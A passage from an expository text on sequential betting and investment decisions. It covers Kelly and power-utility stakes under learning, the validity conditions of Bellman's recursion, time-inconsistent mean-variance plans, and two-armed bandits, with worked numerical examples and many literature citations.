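Two bets are enough to show the effect. Suppose the prior is Beta(2, 1), so that the first bet wins with probability 2/3, or odds of 2 to 1. If it were the only bet, the ratio (1 + f)/(1 − f) would be 2² = 4 for h = 1/2, 2 for the logarithm and √2 for h = −1, giving stakes of 0.600, 0.333 and 0.172.

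If a second bet follows, winning the first raises the chance of winning the second to 3/4, and losing the first lowers it to 1/2. At 1/2 the second bet is not worth taking, so A(1/2) = 1. For h = 1/2, A(3/4) is √1.25, or 1.118. This raises the odds in the formula from 2 to 2.236, whose square is 5, and a ratio of 5 gives a stake of 0.667. For h = −1, A(3/4) is 0.933, which lowers the odds to 1.866. The square root of 1.866 is 1.366, which gives a stake of 0.155.

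| Goal | Stake if this is the only bet | First stake of two | Second stake after a win | Second stake after a loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h = 1/2 | 0.600 | 0.667 | 0.800 | 0 |
| Logarithm | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.500 | 0 |
| h = −1 | 0.172 | 0.155 | 0.268 | 0 |

Both gamblers believe the first bet has a 67% chance of winning, but the one with h = 1/2 stakes as if the chance were 69%, and the one with h = −1 as if it were 65%. If they knew the chance was exactly 2/3, their first stakes would be 0.600 and 0.172 of their capital, respectively, however many bets remained.

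The stakes move in opposite directions because a win brings good news about the next bet as well as money, and the sign of h determines whether that news makes an extra dollar more or less valuable. Suppose the later bets will multiply wealth by m. An extra dollar today then becomes m dollars, but the gambler will also be m times richer, so the utility each of those dollars adds is multiplied by m^(h−1). The extra dollar is therefore worth m^h times as much as it would be without the later bets. If h is positive, m^h rises with m, so the gambler wants more money when the next bet is good and stakes more on a win. If h is negative, m^h falls as m rises, so the gambler wants more money when the next bet is poor and stakes less to have more left after a loss. With the logarithm, m^0 = 1 and the two effects cancel.

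Economists call this adjustment hedging demand. Bäuerle and Grether (2017), in *Extremal Behavior of Long-Term Investors with Power Utility*, write the best holding as Merton's share at the current estimate of μ, plus the hedging demand. Because of this extra term, certainty equivalence, which gave the right stake for log utility, fails for power utility. The term vanishes as the horizon nears, because no later decisions remain, and as h approaches zero. *Power Utility Maximization with Expert Opinions at Fixed Arrival Times* (2023) finds the same split for investors who watch prices and also receive analysts' opinions on fixed dates.

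Jacquier and Polson (2012), in *Asset Allocation in Finance*, note that a risk-averse investor may put a little money into a bet with unfavourable odds because the odds may later improve. For example, a gambler might face two even-money bets with a Beta(0.98, 1.02) prior and be allowed to back only wins. The first bet has a 49% chance of winning. A gambler with h = 1/2 stakes 0.9% of wealth on it, but gamblers with h = −1 or logarithmic utility stake nothing. When the results are visible whatever the stake, the prospect of learning justifies an unfavourable bet only if the gambler is also less risk-averse than one with logarithmic utility.

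### What happens over long horizons

The effect can become extreme when there are more bets to come. Bäuerle and Grether consider a share whose average return is one of several known values, all above the interest rate. As the horizon grows, an investor with positive h ends up investing as if the highest value were certain, and an investor with negative h as if the lowest were. This happens whatever probabilities the investor gives to the values, so an investor with positive h may be acting on a very unlikely value.

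The same thing happens with even-money bets. Suppose θ is equally likely to be 0.55 or 0.65. A gambler with h = 1/2 stakes 38.5% of wealth with one bet left, 41.7% with ten, 52.7% with fifty and 54.9% with a hundred, approaching 55.0%, the optimal stake if θ were known to be 0.65. With h = −1, the stake falls from 10.1% with one bet left towards 5.0%, the optimal stake if θ were known to be 0.55, as the number of remaining bets grows. The logarithmic gambler stakes 20% regardless of how many bets are left.

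Compounding explains the drift towards one extreme. For h = 1/2, knowing that θ is 0.65 would multiply the value of the game over a hundred bets by A(0.65)^100, or about 74, compared with only 1.6 for 0.55. The better case therefore dominates the average even though it is no more likely. For h = −1, the gambler minimises an average, and the factors are 0.10 for 0.65 and 0.78 for 0.55, so the worse case dominates.

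A formula for the size of the effect comes from Bismuth, Guéant and Pu (2016), in *Portfolio choice, portfolio liquidation, and portfolio transition under drift uncertainty*. They combine Bayesian learning with the continuous-time Bellman equation. For one share, if the investor's current distribution for μ is normal with mean μ̂ and variance c, and T years remain, the best holding is

[(μ̂ − r)/s²] / [1 − h(1 + cT/s²)].

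Setting h to zero leaves (μ̂ − r)/s², which does not depend on the horizon T. For other values of h, the horizon matters through cT/s², the ratio of future evidence to evidence already observed.

The earlier stock has a standard deviation of 20% a year and an uncertainty of 5 percentage points about its average return. If investors expect it to beat cash by 4 points, a logarithmic investor puts 100% of wealth in it at every horizon. An investor with h = −1 holds 50% if the horizon is very short, 33% if it is 16 years and 25% if it is 32. An investor with h = 1/2 borrows to hold 200% at a very short horizon and 400% at eight years. At 16 years this investor has no best holding, because expected utility becomes infinite. A normal distribution gives some probability to enormous average returns, and over a long enough horizon the gains rise faster with the size of the average return than its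 probability falls.

Bismuth and colleagues use the term "learning-anticipation effect" for the influence of future learning on today's holding. In their example, an investor with exponential utility and 16 years to go starts with half the amount that certainty equivalence recommends and works up to the full amount. They interpret this as prudence, with the investor waiting for a better estimate. That explanation seems incomplete, since the investor sees the same prices whatever the holding, and an investor with h = 1/2 faces the same uncertainty but buys more.

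A result in Jacquier and Polson's survey also counts against it. In that result, an investor chooses one share of wealth at the start and keeps rebalancing to it, without learning from later prices. If c is s² divided by the number of years of past data, the same formula gives the best share. So an investor who will learn and one who will not should start with the same share, although only the first will revise it. For both, an error about μ affects every remaining year in the same direction, which makes distant wealth much more uncertain.

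The survey's figures for the US stock market are an average return 5.7 percentage points above cash and a standard deviation of 16%. If these were known exactly, the logarithmic investor would hold 223% of wealth in shares and an investor with h = −2 would hold 74%. If the average instead had to be estimated from 60 years of data, the formula would lower the h = −2 investor's share to 56% for a 30-year horizon and leave the logarithmic investor's unchanged.

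A longer horizon does not call for fewer shares if bad years tend to be followed by good ones, which would make shares less risky over long periods. Jacquier and Polson (2010), in *Simulation-based-Estimation in Portfolio Selection*, contrast this effect with the finding of Jacquier, Kane and Marcus (2005) that uncertainty about the average return has a much stronger effect in the opposite direction. Wachter (2010), in *Asset Allocation*, reviews a model by Nicholas Barberis that includes both effects, in which an investor with a relative risk aversion of 5 (h = −4) buys once and then holds. This investor buys more shares as the horizon lengthens, except at the very longest horizons. Accounting for parameter uncertainty changes the answer noticeably only at horizons of five years or more. The two sets of results differ mainly because of different assumptions about whether returns are predictable.

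Ignoring hedging demand often loses little. In the two-bet game, a gambler with $100 and h = 1/2 values the best policy as much as $133.33 in hand, and the myopic policy as much as $133.09. For h = −1, the figures are $107.18 and $107.15. *Portfolio Optimization with Interacting Fast and Slow Latent Drift Factors* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for a market in which average returns keep changing. At relative risk aversions of 2, 5 and 10, it finds that the myopic portfolio captures nearly all the gain from trading over a few years, though the loss grows with the horizon and risk aversion.

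### Is the logarithm right for everyone?

Samuelson argued for decades that sensible long-term investors need not have logarithmic utility. If they all did, the question of other goals would matter less. The Economist's *When does the case for long-term investment make sense?* recounts a lunch at which he offered a colleague a favourable bet on a coin. The colleague turned it down but said he would take a hundred of them. Samuelson thought this was a mistake because a hundred bets make an overall loss unlikely but also bring a small chance of a far larger one.

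Samuelson (2011) raises a similar objection to Kelly's rule in *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences*, first published in 1971. He rejects the belief that maximising expected log-growth at every stage comes close to maximising any expected utility if the sequence is long enough. The average log-growth per bet converges by the law of large numbers, but utility depends on the total. The spread of that total grows with the square root of the number of bets, and taking the exponential to get back to wealth magnifies the differences.

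In letters to Ziemba, Samuelson made the point with three investors who have different utilities of wealth w: √w for Tom, ln w for Dick and −1/w for Harriet. In each period a stock either quadruples or falls to a quarter of its value, with equal probability, and cash earns nothing. The best share of wealth to hold in the stock is 100% for Tom, 50% for Dick and 2/9 for Harriet. Samuelson asked what happens if Dick persuades Harriet to hold 50%, and whether the harm to her wears off over many periods.

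Harriet's loss from using Dick's policy grows with the number of periods. Her own policy multiplies wealth by 5/3 or 5/6, and one period of it is worth as much to her as a sure 11% gain. Dick's policy multiplies wealth by 2.5 or 0.625. The average of 1/2.5 and 1/0.625 is one, so Dick's policy is no better than cash for her. Each dollar invested in her own policy is worth $2.87 to her after ten periods and about $37,600 after a hundred, while a dollar invested in Dick's is still worth $1.

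Yet Dick will probably be richer. His typical fortune after ten periods is $9.31, against Harriet's $5.17, and the chance that he is ahead rises from 62% after ten periods to 96% after a hundred. Harriet cares more about the bad runs. Ten falls in a row would leave Dick with less than a cent and Harriet with 16 cents. Breiman's theorems show that Dick will almost surely overtake her, but this gives her no reason to change her policy.

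Ziemba, who has long recommended Kelly betting and used it himself, accepts that Samuelson's objections are theoretically correct. One of them is that a Kelly bettor can do very badly even in a long, favourable game. Ziemba and Donald Hausch had run 1,000 simulations of 700 bets, starting each run with $1,000. Each bet had an expected profit of 14% of the stake. Full Kelly betting ended above $1,000 in 870 runs and above $100,000 in 166, but its worst run ended with $18. Half-Kelly betting, which is close to what Harriet would choose, ended above $1,000 in 954 runs and above $100,000 in only one, and its worst run ended with $145.

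The waiting time is also a practical problem for anyone relying on Breiman's results. *On the Extensive Number of Plays to Achieve Superior Performance* finds that the logarithmic strategy can take very many rounds to outperform others when the investments are risky, as business ventures often are. When risk is low, a moderate number may be enough.

Some defenders try to justify the logarithm without treating it as a matter of taste. *The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox* argues that Daniel Bernoulli, who proposed logarithmic utility in the eighteenth century, had unknowingly replaced an average over possible outcomes with the growth rate of one person's wealth over time. On this view, the logarithm comes from the way wealth multiplies, and letting people choose any utility they like could excuse reckless bets. This is Kelly's reasoning, and it explains why the logarithm measures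 growth, but not why Harriet should want the fastest growth if she minds bad runs more than Dick does.

Harry Markowitz, the founder of modern portfolio theory, offered a narrower defence, which Ziemba quotes. He thought it reasonable to say that the portfolio with the higher expected log-growth does better in the long run, since it almost surely ends up ahead for good. He added that this does not oblige an investor with a finite life to choose it. He also identified the assumption on which the two sides differ. If an investor's utility for final wealth stays the same however long the game lasts, Samuelson is right. If the investor's utility for the growth rate achieved stays the same instead, the logarithmic rule becomes optimal as the game gets longer.

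Few people who work on the Kelly criterion now dispute Samuelson's main point, that the criterion is not optimal for all investors, even in the long run. Tepelyan and Lam (2026) cite him for this in a footnote in *Efficient Multivariate Kelly Optimization Reveals Sigmoidal Scaling Laws*, which develops faster ways to compute Kelly stakes for many simultaneous bets.

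## When is the recursion valid?

Bellman justified the recursion by arguing that replacing the rest of a policy with something better improves the whole policy. Furukawa and Iwamoto (1976), in *Dynamic Programming on Recursive Reward Systems*, point out that he never stated this argument in precise mathematical terms, so it was unclear which problems it covered. The argument can fail because the state omits relevant information, because improving the rest of the policy does not improve the whole, because the decision-maker's preferences or memory change along the way, or because no finite best value exists. Adding information to the state often repairs the failure.

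### What must the state contain?

A recursion on wealth alone is valid only if two people with the same wealth and the same number of bets left have the same prospects. Trading costs violate this condition. Suppose a share rises by 20% with probability 0.55 and otherwise falls by 20%, and each trade incurs a fee of 3% of the amount traded. One investor has $100 in cash, and another has $50 in cash and $50 in shares. Both want to maximise the expected logarithm of wealth one period from now, with shares counted at their market price.

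The investor with cash should not buy, because the expected gain of 2% is smaller than the fee. The other investor already has the Kelly fraction, 50%, in shares and should keep it, which gives an expected log-growth of 0.005 nats. The two have the same wealth but different maximum expected log-growth, so the value function cannot depend on wealth alone.

The recursion is valid again if the state records cash and shares separately, but the myopic rule is not optimal. With two periods left, the investor with cash should buy some shares after all, because the expected gain from holding them for both periods is 4.04% and the fee for buying is still 3%.

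A limit on losses from the peak causes a similar problem. Suppose a fund manager promises never to let the fund fall more than 20% below its highest level so far, and bets at even money with a 60% chance of winning. If the fund stands at $100 and has never been higher, the manager may stake $20, the full Kelly stake. If it stands at $100 but was once at $120, the manager may stake only $4. The state must therefore include the peak as well as current wealth. The myopic rule fails here too. With two bets left and the fund at its peak of $100, the best first stake is about $14 rather than the myopic $20, because losing $20 would rule out a second bet.

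Other constraints work the same way. Furukawa and Iwamoto treat a problem with two limits on the decisions by giving the state two coordinates, each recording how much of one limit remains. A traveller with limited money and days, for example, would need to keep track of how much of each is left.

The state also doesn't need to include everything observed. A 1964 paper by the American statistician David Blackwell, whose abstract is reproduced in Celebratio Mathematica, considers someone who observes x and y and then acts. If the reward depends only on y and the action, and x and y have a known joint distribution, letting the action depend on x has no benefit. Blackwell used this result to show when a policy can ignore the past. He also found that using x sometimes helps when the distribution is unknown.

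### A better remainder must improve the whole

Furukawa and Iwamoto require the objective to be recursive, meaning that it can be calculated backward by combining the last reward with the final payoff, then the reward before that with the result, and so on to the start. They also require it to be monotone, meaning that a higher value for the remaining stages never lowers the total. Sums meet both conditions, and so do products of nonnegative factors, so the recursion works for both logarithmic and power utility. The conditions also cover towers of exponents. For example, Furukawa and Iwamoto use the recursion to find that, for whole numbers x, y and z that are each at least 2 and add up to 9, the largest value of x^(y^z) is 2^(3^4), or 2^81.

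Negative factors break monotonicity, so backward induction can miss the best choice. Suppose someone wants the largest product of two numbers, choosing −3 or 2 first and −4 or 5 second. Backward induction selects 5 for the second number, then 2 for the first, giving a product of 10. But the largest product is 12, from −3 and −4, because a larger second number makes the product smaller when the first is negative. Keeping track of both the largest and the smallest possible second number would fix the calculation.

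Mitten (1964), in *Composition Principles for Synthesis of Optimal Multistage Processes*, gave simple conditions on how returns combine that allow an optimal process to be built from optimal parts. Denardo (1966), in *Elements of sequential decision processes*, proved that for a broad class of problems a single policy is optimal from every state.

Furukawa and Iwamoto added a distinction between two kinds of monotonicity. If a better remainder never makes the total worse, the recursion gives the right value. Bellman's full principle, that every optimal policy continues optimally, requires a better remainder to make the total strictly better. For example, a chain is only as strong as its weakest link. If the first link can hold 3 tonnes, a second link that holds 5 tonnes makes as good a chain as one that holds 9. A policy that picks the 5-tonne link is optimal for the whole chain, although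 its second decision is not optimal on its own.

When outcomes are uncertain, there is another requirement, because the recursion replaces the uncertain remainder with its expected value. For example, a long jumper is ranked by their best jump. On the last attempt, a cautious jump reaches 7.6 metres for certain, while an all-out jump reaches 7.0 or 8.0 metres with equal probability. The cautious jump is longer on average, 7.6 metres against 7.5, and it is the better choice if the jumper's best so far is 7.0 metres. But if the best so far is 7.5 metres, the all-out jump is better, because it gives an expected best of 7.75 metres against 7.6.

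The last jump therefore can't be chosen by its expected length alone. Furukawa and Iwamoto accordingly allow objectives based on the largest or smallest reward only in deterministic problems. Adding the best jump so far to the state turns the problem into an ordinary one with a payoff at the end.

### Why a mean-variance investor abandons the plan

Many investors judge a portfolio by its mean and variance, as Markowitz proposed. Over a single period this causes no difficulty for the calculation, but over several periods the recursion fails. Suppose a gambler has $100 and two even-money bets, each with a 60% chance of winning. The gambler can stake any amount and wants to maximise

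expected final wealth − (variance of final wealth)/96.

A bet of a dollars adds 0.2a to expected wealth and 0.96a² to the variance. If it is the only bet left, the gambler maximises 0.2a − 0.96a²/96 = 0.2a − 0.01a², so the best stake is $10 whatever the gambler's wealth. The 96 was chosen to make the numbers round.

With two bets, the law of total variance splits the variance of final wealth, X, into two parts:

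Var(X) = E[Var(X | first result)] + Var(E[X | first result]).

The expected variance remaining after the first bet causes no problem, since the gambler can reduce it separately after a win and after a loss. The other term measures how much the gambler's expected final wealth differs between these two cases. It depends on the second stakes as well as the first, but it is not part of the problem the gambler faces in either case.

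*Time-consistency in the mean-variance problem* (Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz, 2023) gives a formula for the best plan. For each of these two bets, the plan is to stake 20% of the gap between current wealth and a target of $152.08. The first stake is $10.42, and the second is $8.33 after a win or $12.50 after a loss.

Under this plan, expected final wealth is $112.08 after a win and $92.08 after a loss. The variance between these two figures is 96, and the average variance remaining after the first bet is 100, for a total of 196. The larger stake after a loss brings the two expected values closer together. If the second stake were $10 in both cases, the variance between them would be 104.

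Once the first bet is over, the gambler no longer has a reason to bring the two cases together, because only one has happened. Staking $10 now gives a better combination of mean and variance than the planned $8.33 after a win or the planned $12.50 after a loss. The gambler therefore abandons the plan either way, even though nothing unexpected has happened. Czichowsky (2012) gives the same explanation in *Time-Consistent Mean-Variance Portfolio Selection in Discrete and Continuous Time*. The investor at first plans to use later trades to offset the risk of earlier ones, but that risk no longer exists when the later trades are due.

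Czichowsky mentions another explanation, that mean-variance preferences are not monotone. This gambler would refuse a free lottery ticket with a 10% chance of paying $200. The ticket adds $20 to expected wealth, but its variance of 3,600 carries a penalty of 37.5. Someone who can prefer less money to more violates the condition behind Bellman's substitution argument.

### Commitment or equilibrium

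One response is to commit to the original plan, for example by instructing a broker who will not accept changes. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz show how to compute such a plan with ordinary backward induction. The variance of final wealth X is the smallest value of E[(X − b)²] over all numbers b. For any fixed b, the objective is the expected value of a function of final wealth, so the recursion is valid. One can solve the problem for each b and choose the b that gives the best result.

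The other response, proposed by the economist Robert Strotz in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955), is that someone who cannot commit should choose the best plan among those they will actually follow. His subject was discounting. Suppose a person counts today's pleasures in full and all later ones at half. Offered 10 units of pleasure tomorrow or 15 the day after, they value the options at 5 and 7.5 and plan to wait for the 15. A day later they value the options at 10 and 7.5 and no longer want to wait. Discounting by the same proportion for each day of delay avoids the reversal because the ratio between the two values stays the same.

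Strotz's approach treats the person at each stage as a separate player in a game. Each player chooses the best action given what the later players will do, and the result is an equilibrium among successive selves. In the betting example, the second player will stake $10 whatever happens, and the first player's best reply is also to stake $10.

| Policy | First stake | Second stake after a win | Second stake after a loss | Variance | Mean − variance/96 |
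|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | $10.42 | $8.33 | $12.50 | 196.0 | 102.042 |
| Plan made, then abandoned | $10.42 | $10 | $10 | 200.2 | 101.998 |
| Equilibrium | $10 | $10 | $10 | 192.0 | 102.000 |

The differences are small with two bets but grow quickly. Over 20 bets, commitment would raise the score from 100 to 130.3 if the gambler can borrow, while the equilibrium policy would raise it to 120. Backward induction produces the equilibrium policy, but Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz emphasise that this does not make it the best policy for the original goal.

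Basak and Chabakauri (2010), in *Dynamic Mean-Variance Asset Allocation*, derived the equilibrium portfolios for investors who trade continuously. Tomas Björk and Agatha Murgoci developed a general version and, according to *Existence of Markov equilibrium control in discrete time* (2023), proved that the equilibrium value satisfies an extended Bellman equation, which includes extra terms for the change in preferences. However, *Time Inconsistent Stochastic Control in Continuous Time* (2016) lists the existence and uniqueness of solutions to the continuous-time equations as an open problem. More recent work, such as *Variance strikes back* (2025), considers many players who interact with one another and with their own future selves.

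Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz restore the ordinary Bellman equation by changing the state from the gambler's wealth to the probability distribution of that wealth, as seen from the start. A rule that assigns a stake to each level of wealth determines the next distribution, so the new problem involves no chance. Its solution is the commitment policy, which is now consistent over time. But a gambler who follows it after a win must still give weight to what would have happened after a loss. The larger state makes the plan easier to calculate, but it doesn't seem to give a gambler who cares only about the remaining risk a reason to follow it.

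### Forgotten information

The recursion can also fail if the decision-maker forgets something. Suppose a commuter can park in one of two garages. Each morning one is two minutes closer, and both are equally likely to be the closer one. By evening the commuter has forgotten which garage the car is in, and looking in the wrong one first adds ten minutes.

Backward induction starts with the evening decision, but the best garage to try depends on the commuter's parking rule. If the commuter always parks in the closer garage, the evening search takes five minutes on average. Always parking on the left adds one minute on average in the morning and no search time in the evening. The value of the evening problem is undefined until the morning rule is set, so the commuter must choose both rules together. Writing down the garage each morning would restore the recursion, and the commuter could then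 always park in the closer garage.

### Sets of priors

Judging each plan by its lowest expected utility over a set of priors can also cause a decision-maker to change their mind, even if they update every prior by Bayes' rule. For example, suppose an urn contains 30 red balls and 60 others, which are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Someone draws a ball. If it is yellow, the player wins $100. Otherwise, the player must bet on red or black and wins $100 if the bet is right.

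Before the draw, planning to bet on black is safer. That plan wins if the ball is black or yellow, and 60 of the 90 balls are. Planning to bet on red wins if the ball is red or yellow, and the chance of that could be as low as one third. If the player then learns that the ball isn't yellow, the lowest chance of black is zero, because there may be no black balls. The lowest chance of red is still one third, so the player switches to red.

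Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider (2003), in *Recursive Multiple-Priors*, identified a condition that rules out such reversals, called rectangularity. The set must allow any first-stage probabilities in it to be combined with any later conditional probabilities in it, even if they come from different priors. The worst case for the whole plan then consists of the worst case at each stage, so the Bellman equation can take the minimum one stage at a time:

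V_N(s) = max over a of min over P of E_P[r + V_{N−1}(s′)],

where s is the current state, s′ the next one, r the reward, and P ranges over the allowed probabilities for the current stage.

The urn violates rectangularity because the number of yellow balls determines the number of black ones. If the chance of yellow is small, the chance of black given that the ball isn't yellow must be large. To make the set of priors rectangular, the player must also allow both chances to be small at once. The worst case for the plan to bet on black then falls from two thirds to zero, so the player plans to bet on red from the start. This is consistent, but the enlarged set leaves out the fact that 60 balls are black or yellow. It even contains a prior under which the ball is certain to be red. For a problem like this, it may be better to commit to the original plan than to discard good information to make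 the recursion valid.

Using sets of priors does not remove other sources of inconsistency. *Time-inconsistent Markovian control problems under model uncertainty* (2020) considers a mean-variance investor who is also unsure of the model. Dynamic programming again fails for the original problem, so the paper instead proposes a policy that each later self would be willing to follow.

### Finite expectations and attainable choices

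Everything so far has assumed that expected values exist, but whether they do depends on the goal. Hakobyan and Lototsky describe a bet whose expected return is infinite but whose best expected log-growth is ln 2, or 0.69 nats, which a gambler gets by staking half of their wealth each time. Every positive stake gives infinite expected wealth, so maximising expected wealth gives no way to choose between them. With more extreme bets, the expected absolute value of the logarithm can also be infinite, and they note that average log-growth then does not settle to any fixed rate.

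The recursion can be badly wrong when values are infinite. *Noncontractive Models* (2019), a chapter of a textbook on dynamic programming, gives an example with two stages. The first-stage cost is random and always finite, but its expected value is infinite. In the second stage, a controller who has not seen the first cost may choose any number, including a negative one, as the second cost. The expected total cost is infinite whatever the controller chooses. The recursion starts with the second stage, where the cost has no lower limit, so the optimal value there is minus infinity. Adding any finite first-stage cost still gives minus infinity, so the recursion gives an optimal expected cost of minus infinity instead of plus infinity.

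There may also be no best choice, even when all the values are finite. Suppose a gambler faces even-money bets that always win but must keep some money back. Whatever fraction the gambler stakes, a slightly larger one is better. This does little harm, because staking 99.9% gives log-growth only 0.0005 nats per bet below the unattainable limit of ln 2, or 0.005 nats over ten bets.

Near-optimal choices are good enough here because a small loss in the remainder causes only a small loss in the total. Furukawa and Iwamoto impose this as a condition, and drop it if every maximum is attainable. Another example from *Noncontractive Models*, restated as a game with rewards, shows why the condition matters. At each stage, a player names a number below 1. The score from any stage onwards is the number named there, plus the score from the next stage onwards if that score is at least 1. The last number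 is below 1, so it doesn't count towards the previous stage's score. That score is then also below 1, and the same holds back to the first stage, so every policy's total is below 1. But the recursion uses the upper limit of 1 as if the player could reach it. It adds 1 at every stage, so it gives a value of 10 for a game with ten stages.

With a continuous range of states, picking a good action for each state separately can produce a rule so irregular that its expected result is undefined. The task of avoiding this is called measurable selection. The problem doesn't arise with finitely many states and actions. Blackwell faced it in his 1965 work on discounted problems. In 1974 he, David Freedman and Michael Orkin proved that, for a wide class of problems, the recursion gives the right value and suitably regular policies can come arbitrarily close to it. Bertsekas (2022), in *Abstract Dynamic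 Programming*, points to his 1978 book with Steven Shreve for much of the general theory.

### Processes that never end

Backward induction needs a last stage. If betting continues forever, total expected log-growth is infinite whether a gambler stakes 10% or 20% on the 60% bet, so the total cannot show which policy is better.

Discounting multiplies each round's reward by a factor β below one for every round of delay, which makes the total finite. If the reward is the log-growth from each round, the Kelly gambler's total is L(0.6)/(1 − β). With β = 0.99, this is 2.01 nats, compared with 1.50 for staking 10%. The best stake is unchanged, but the first 100 rounds get 63% of the weight.

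Discounting also makes the Bellman equation easier to solve. If two guesses at the value function differ by at most d, applying the right-hand side of the equation to both leaves them at most βd apart. Mathematicians call this property contraction, and Bertsekas credits Denardo with first building a general theory on it in 1967. When rewards are bounded, contraction guarantees a single bounded solution, and applying the equation repeatedly to any bounded guess converges to it. In the betting example with β = 0.99, 230 repetitions starting from zero reduce the error from 2.01 to 0.20 nats.

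Without discounting, the Bellman equation can have many solutions. Suppose someone may collect a dollar and stop, or wait a day and face the same choice again. The value of having this choice, v, satisfies v = max(1, v), which holds for any v of at least 1. Even with the correct value, v = 1, waiting appears to be as good as collecting on any given day, but someone who always waits never gets the dollar. If a dollar tomorrow is worth 99 cents today, the equation becomes v = max(1, 0.99v). Its only solution is v = 1, and the only best action is to collect at once.

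However, contraction is not always necessary. QuantEcon's economics textbook bases its theory mainly on monotonicity, because monotonicity usually holds even where contraction fails.

Another option is to maximise the long-run average reward per round. This requires a different equation,

g + h(s) = max over a of {r(s, a) + E[h(s′)]},

where g is the best average reward and h(s) measures the advantage of starting in state s. Under suitable conditions, a policy that chooses the maximising action in every state achieves the average g.

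The long-run average growth rate doesn't depend on what happens in any finite number of rounds. A gambler who sits out the first million bets and then stakes the Kelly fraction forever has the same long-run growth rate, 0.0201 nats per bet, as one who starts at once. After N rounds, the late starter's average is 0.0201 × (N − 1,000,000)/N, which approaches 0.0201 as N grows. But the late starter has missed about 20,100 nats of growth, so the other gambler is richer by a factor with more than 8,700 digits. The growth lost while learning the chance of winning also leaves the long-run average unchanged, because that loss grows only with the logarithm of the number of bets.

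In 1962 Blackwell studied the undiscounted problem as the limit of discounted problems as the discount factor β approaches 1. His method detects the wasted rounds because the discounted loss from them approaches the full 20,100 nats. Breiman's comparison of total shortfalls also detects them.

The table compares these objectives for a gambler or investor who sees every result no matter how much they stake. "No" in the last column means the myopic rule can fail.

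| Objective | Is the recursion valid? | Is the myopic rule optimal? |
|---|---|---|
| Expected log-growth, stakes unrestricted | Yes | Yes, even while learning |
| Expected log-growth, whole-dollar stakes | Yes | No |
| Expected log-growth with trading costs | Yes, if the state includes holdings | No |
| Expected log-growth with a limit on losses from the peak | Yes, if the state includes the peak | No |
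| Expected power utility, independent bets with known chances | Yes | Yes |
| Expected power utility, unknown chance of winning | Yes, if the state includes what the gambler has learned | No |
| Chance of reaching a target by a deadline | Yes | No |
| Expected size of the best single result | Yes, if the state includes the best result so far | No |
| Mean minus a multiple of the variance | Not with wealth as the state; yes with its whole distribution | No |
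| Lowest expected utility over a set of priors | Yes, if the set is rectangular | No |
| Discounted log-growth, stakes unrestricted | Yes | Yes |
| Long-run average log-growth, independent bets with known chances | Yes, with the equation for averages | Yes, but so are policies that waste a million rounds |

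## When is it worth giving up growth now in order to learn?

So far the gambler's learning has been passive, because every result was visible whatever the stake. Learning is active when the decision-maker's actions affect what they observe, and then even a gambler who maximises expected log-growth must look ahead.

Suppose a gambler attends one of two even-money games in each of two rounds and sees only that game's result. The gambler may bet on either side or stake nothing. Game A has a known 0.6 chance of winning. Game B's chance is unknown, and the gambler has a flat prior over it.

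Under the myopic rule, the gambler chooses game A, which offers 0.0201 nats, over game B, which offers none because its estimated chance is one half. Attending A reveals nothing about B, so the gambler makes the same choice in the second round, for a total of 0.0403 nats. If the gambler attends B first, they earn nothing in the first round, but the result moves the estimate to 2/3 or 1/3. Either way, they can then stake a third of their wealth on the more likely side of B and expect 0.0566 nats. Compared with attending A twice, attending B first gives up 0.0201 nats in the first round and gains 0.0365 in the second.

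The myopic rule does much worse in longer games. Over 100 rounds it earns 2.01 nats, while attending B every time would earn 17.4 on average. When learning was passive, the growth lost by not knowing θ increased only with the logarithm of the number of bets. Here a myopic gambler may lose the same amount of growth every round, because they never see the evidence that would correct their estimate.

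With three rounds, the best policy is to attend B twice, then attend it again if the two results agree and switch to A if they differ. This is worth 0.1505 nats, compared with 0.0604 for attending A three times. The gambler should make all visits to B before any visit to A, because visiting B earlier provides the information sooner without changing what the visit earns.

Information about B is especially useful because the gambler can bet on either side. If the rules allowed bets only on a win, a loss in the first round would send the gambler back to A. Attending B first would then be worth the average of 0.0566 and 0.0201, or 0.0384 nats. Attending A twice would be better, at 0.0403 nats.

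### Foresight for the game, not for the stake

The recursion shows which decision needs foresight. The state is wealth x and the record of m wins and n losses in game B. As with passive learning, the value with N rounds left has the form ln x + C_N(m, n), and the stake affects only the expected log-growth of the current bet. The gambler should therefore stake the Kelly fraction for the chosen game. But a visit to A leaves the record unchanged, while a visit to B adds a win or a loss to it, so the later rounds are worth different amounts after the two games. The choice of game must take this into account:

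C_N(m, n) = max { L(0.6) + C_{N−1}(m, n), L(p_{m,n}) + p_{m,n} C_{N−1}(m + 1, n) + (1 − p_{m,n}) C_{N−1}(m, n + 1) }.

Around 1960 the Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum introduced the term dual control for problems in which the same action both steers a system and reveals how it works. Here, the choice of game affects both earnings and learning, while the stake affects only earnings.

This changes if the gambler must bet on a game to see its result. The Kelly stake on B in the first round is zero, which would now leave the gambler with no information. But a stake of 1% lowers expected log-growth by only 0.00005 nats, and a stake of 0.1% by a hundredth of that. Any positive stake is enough to see the result, so there is no best stake, because a smaller one is always slightly better.

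A minimum stake can reduce growth by more than the information is worth. If the gambler must stake at least 10% of wealth, the first visit to B loses 0.005 nats of expected log-growth and is still worthwhile. At about 18%, the loss equals the benefit of the information, and above that the gambler should attend A twice.

### The two-armed bandit

The standard model of active learning is the two-armed bandit, named after slot machines. Each arm succeeds with its own unknown probability, and the player chooses one arm per round to collect as many successes as possible. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (Jacko, 2019) traces the problem to a 1933 paper by the Yale biostatistician William Thompson. Thompson wanted medical trials to act on early results, however few, instead of waiting for a large sample. Acting early matters most when the disease is rare, because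 patients in the trial are then a large share of everyone the result could help.

Robbins (1952), in *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments*, posed the problem again, apparently without knowing of Thompson's work. In his version, someone tosses one of two coins of unknown bias and receives a dollar for each head. In 1956, Russell Bradt, Selmer Johnson and Samuel Karlin introduced the name "two-armed bandit", and Bellman wrote about what he called the two-machine problem. Both papers studied the case where one arm's probability is known, as in the two-game example. According to Berry and Fristedt (1979), in *Bernoulli One-Armed Bandits*, Bradt and colleagues counted successes over a fixed number of rounds, while Bellman discounted later successes by a constant factor.

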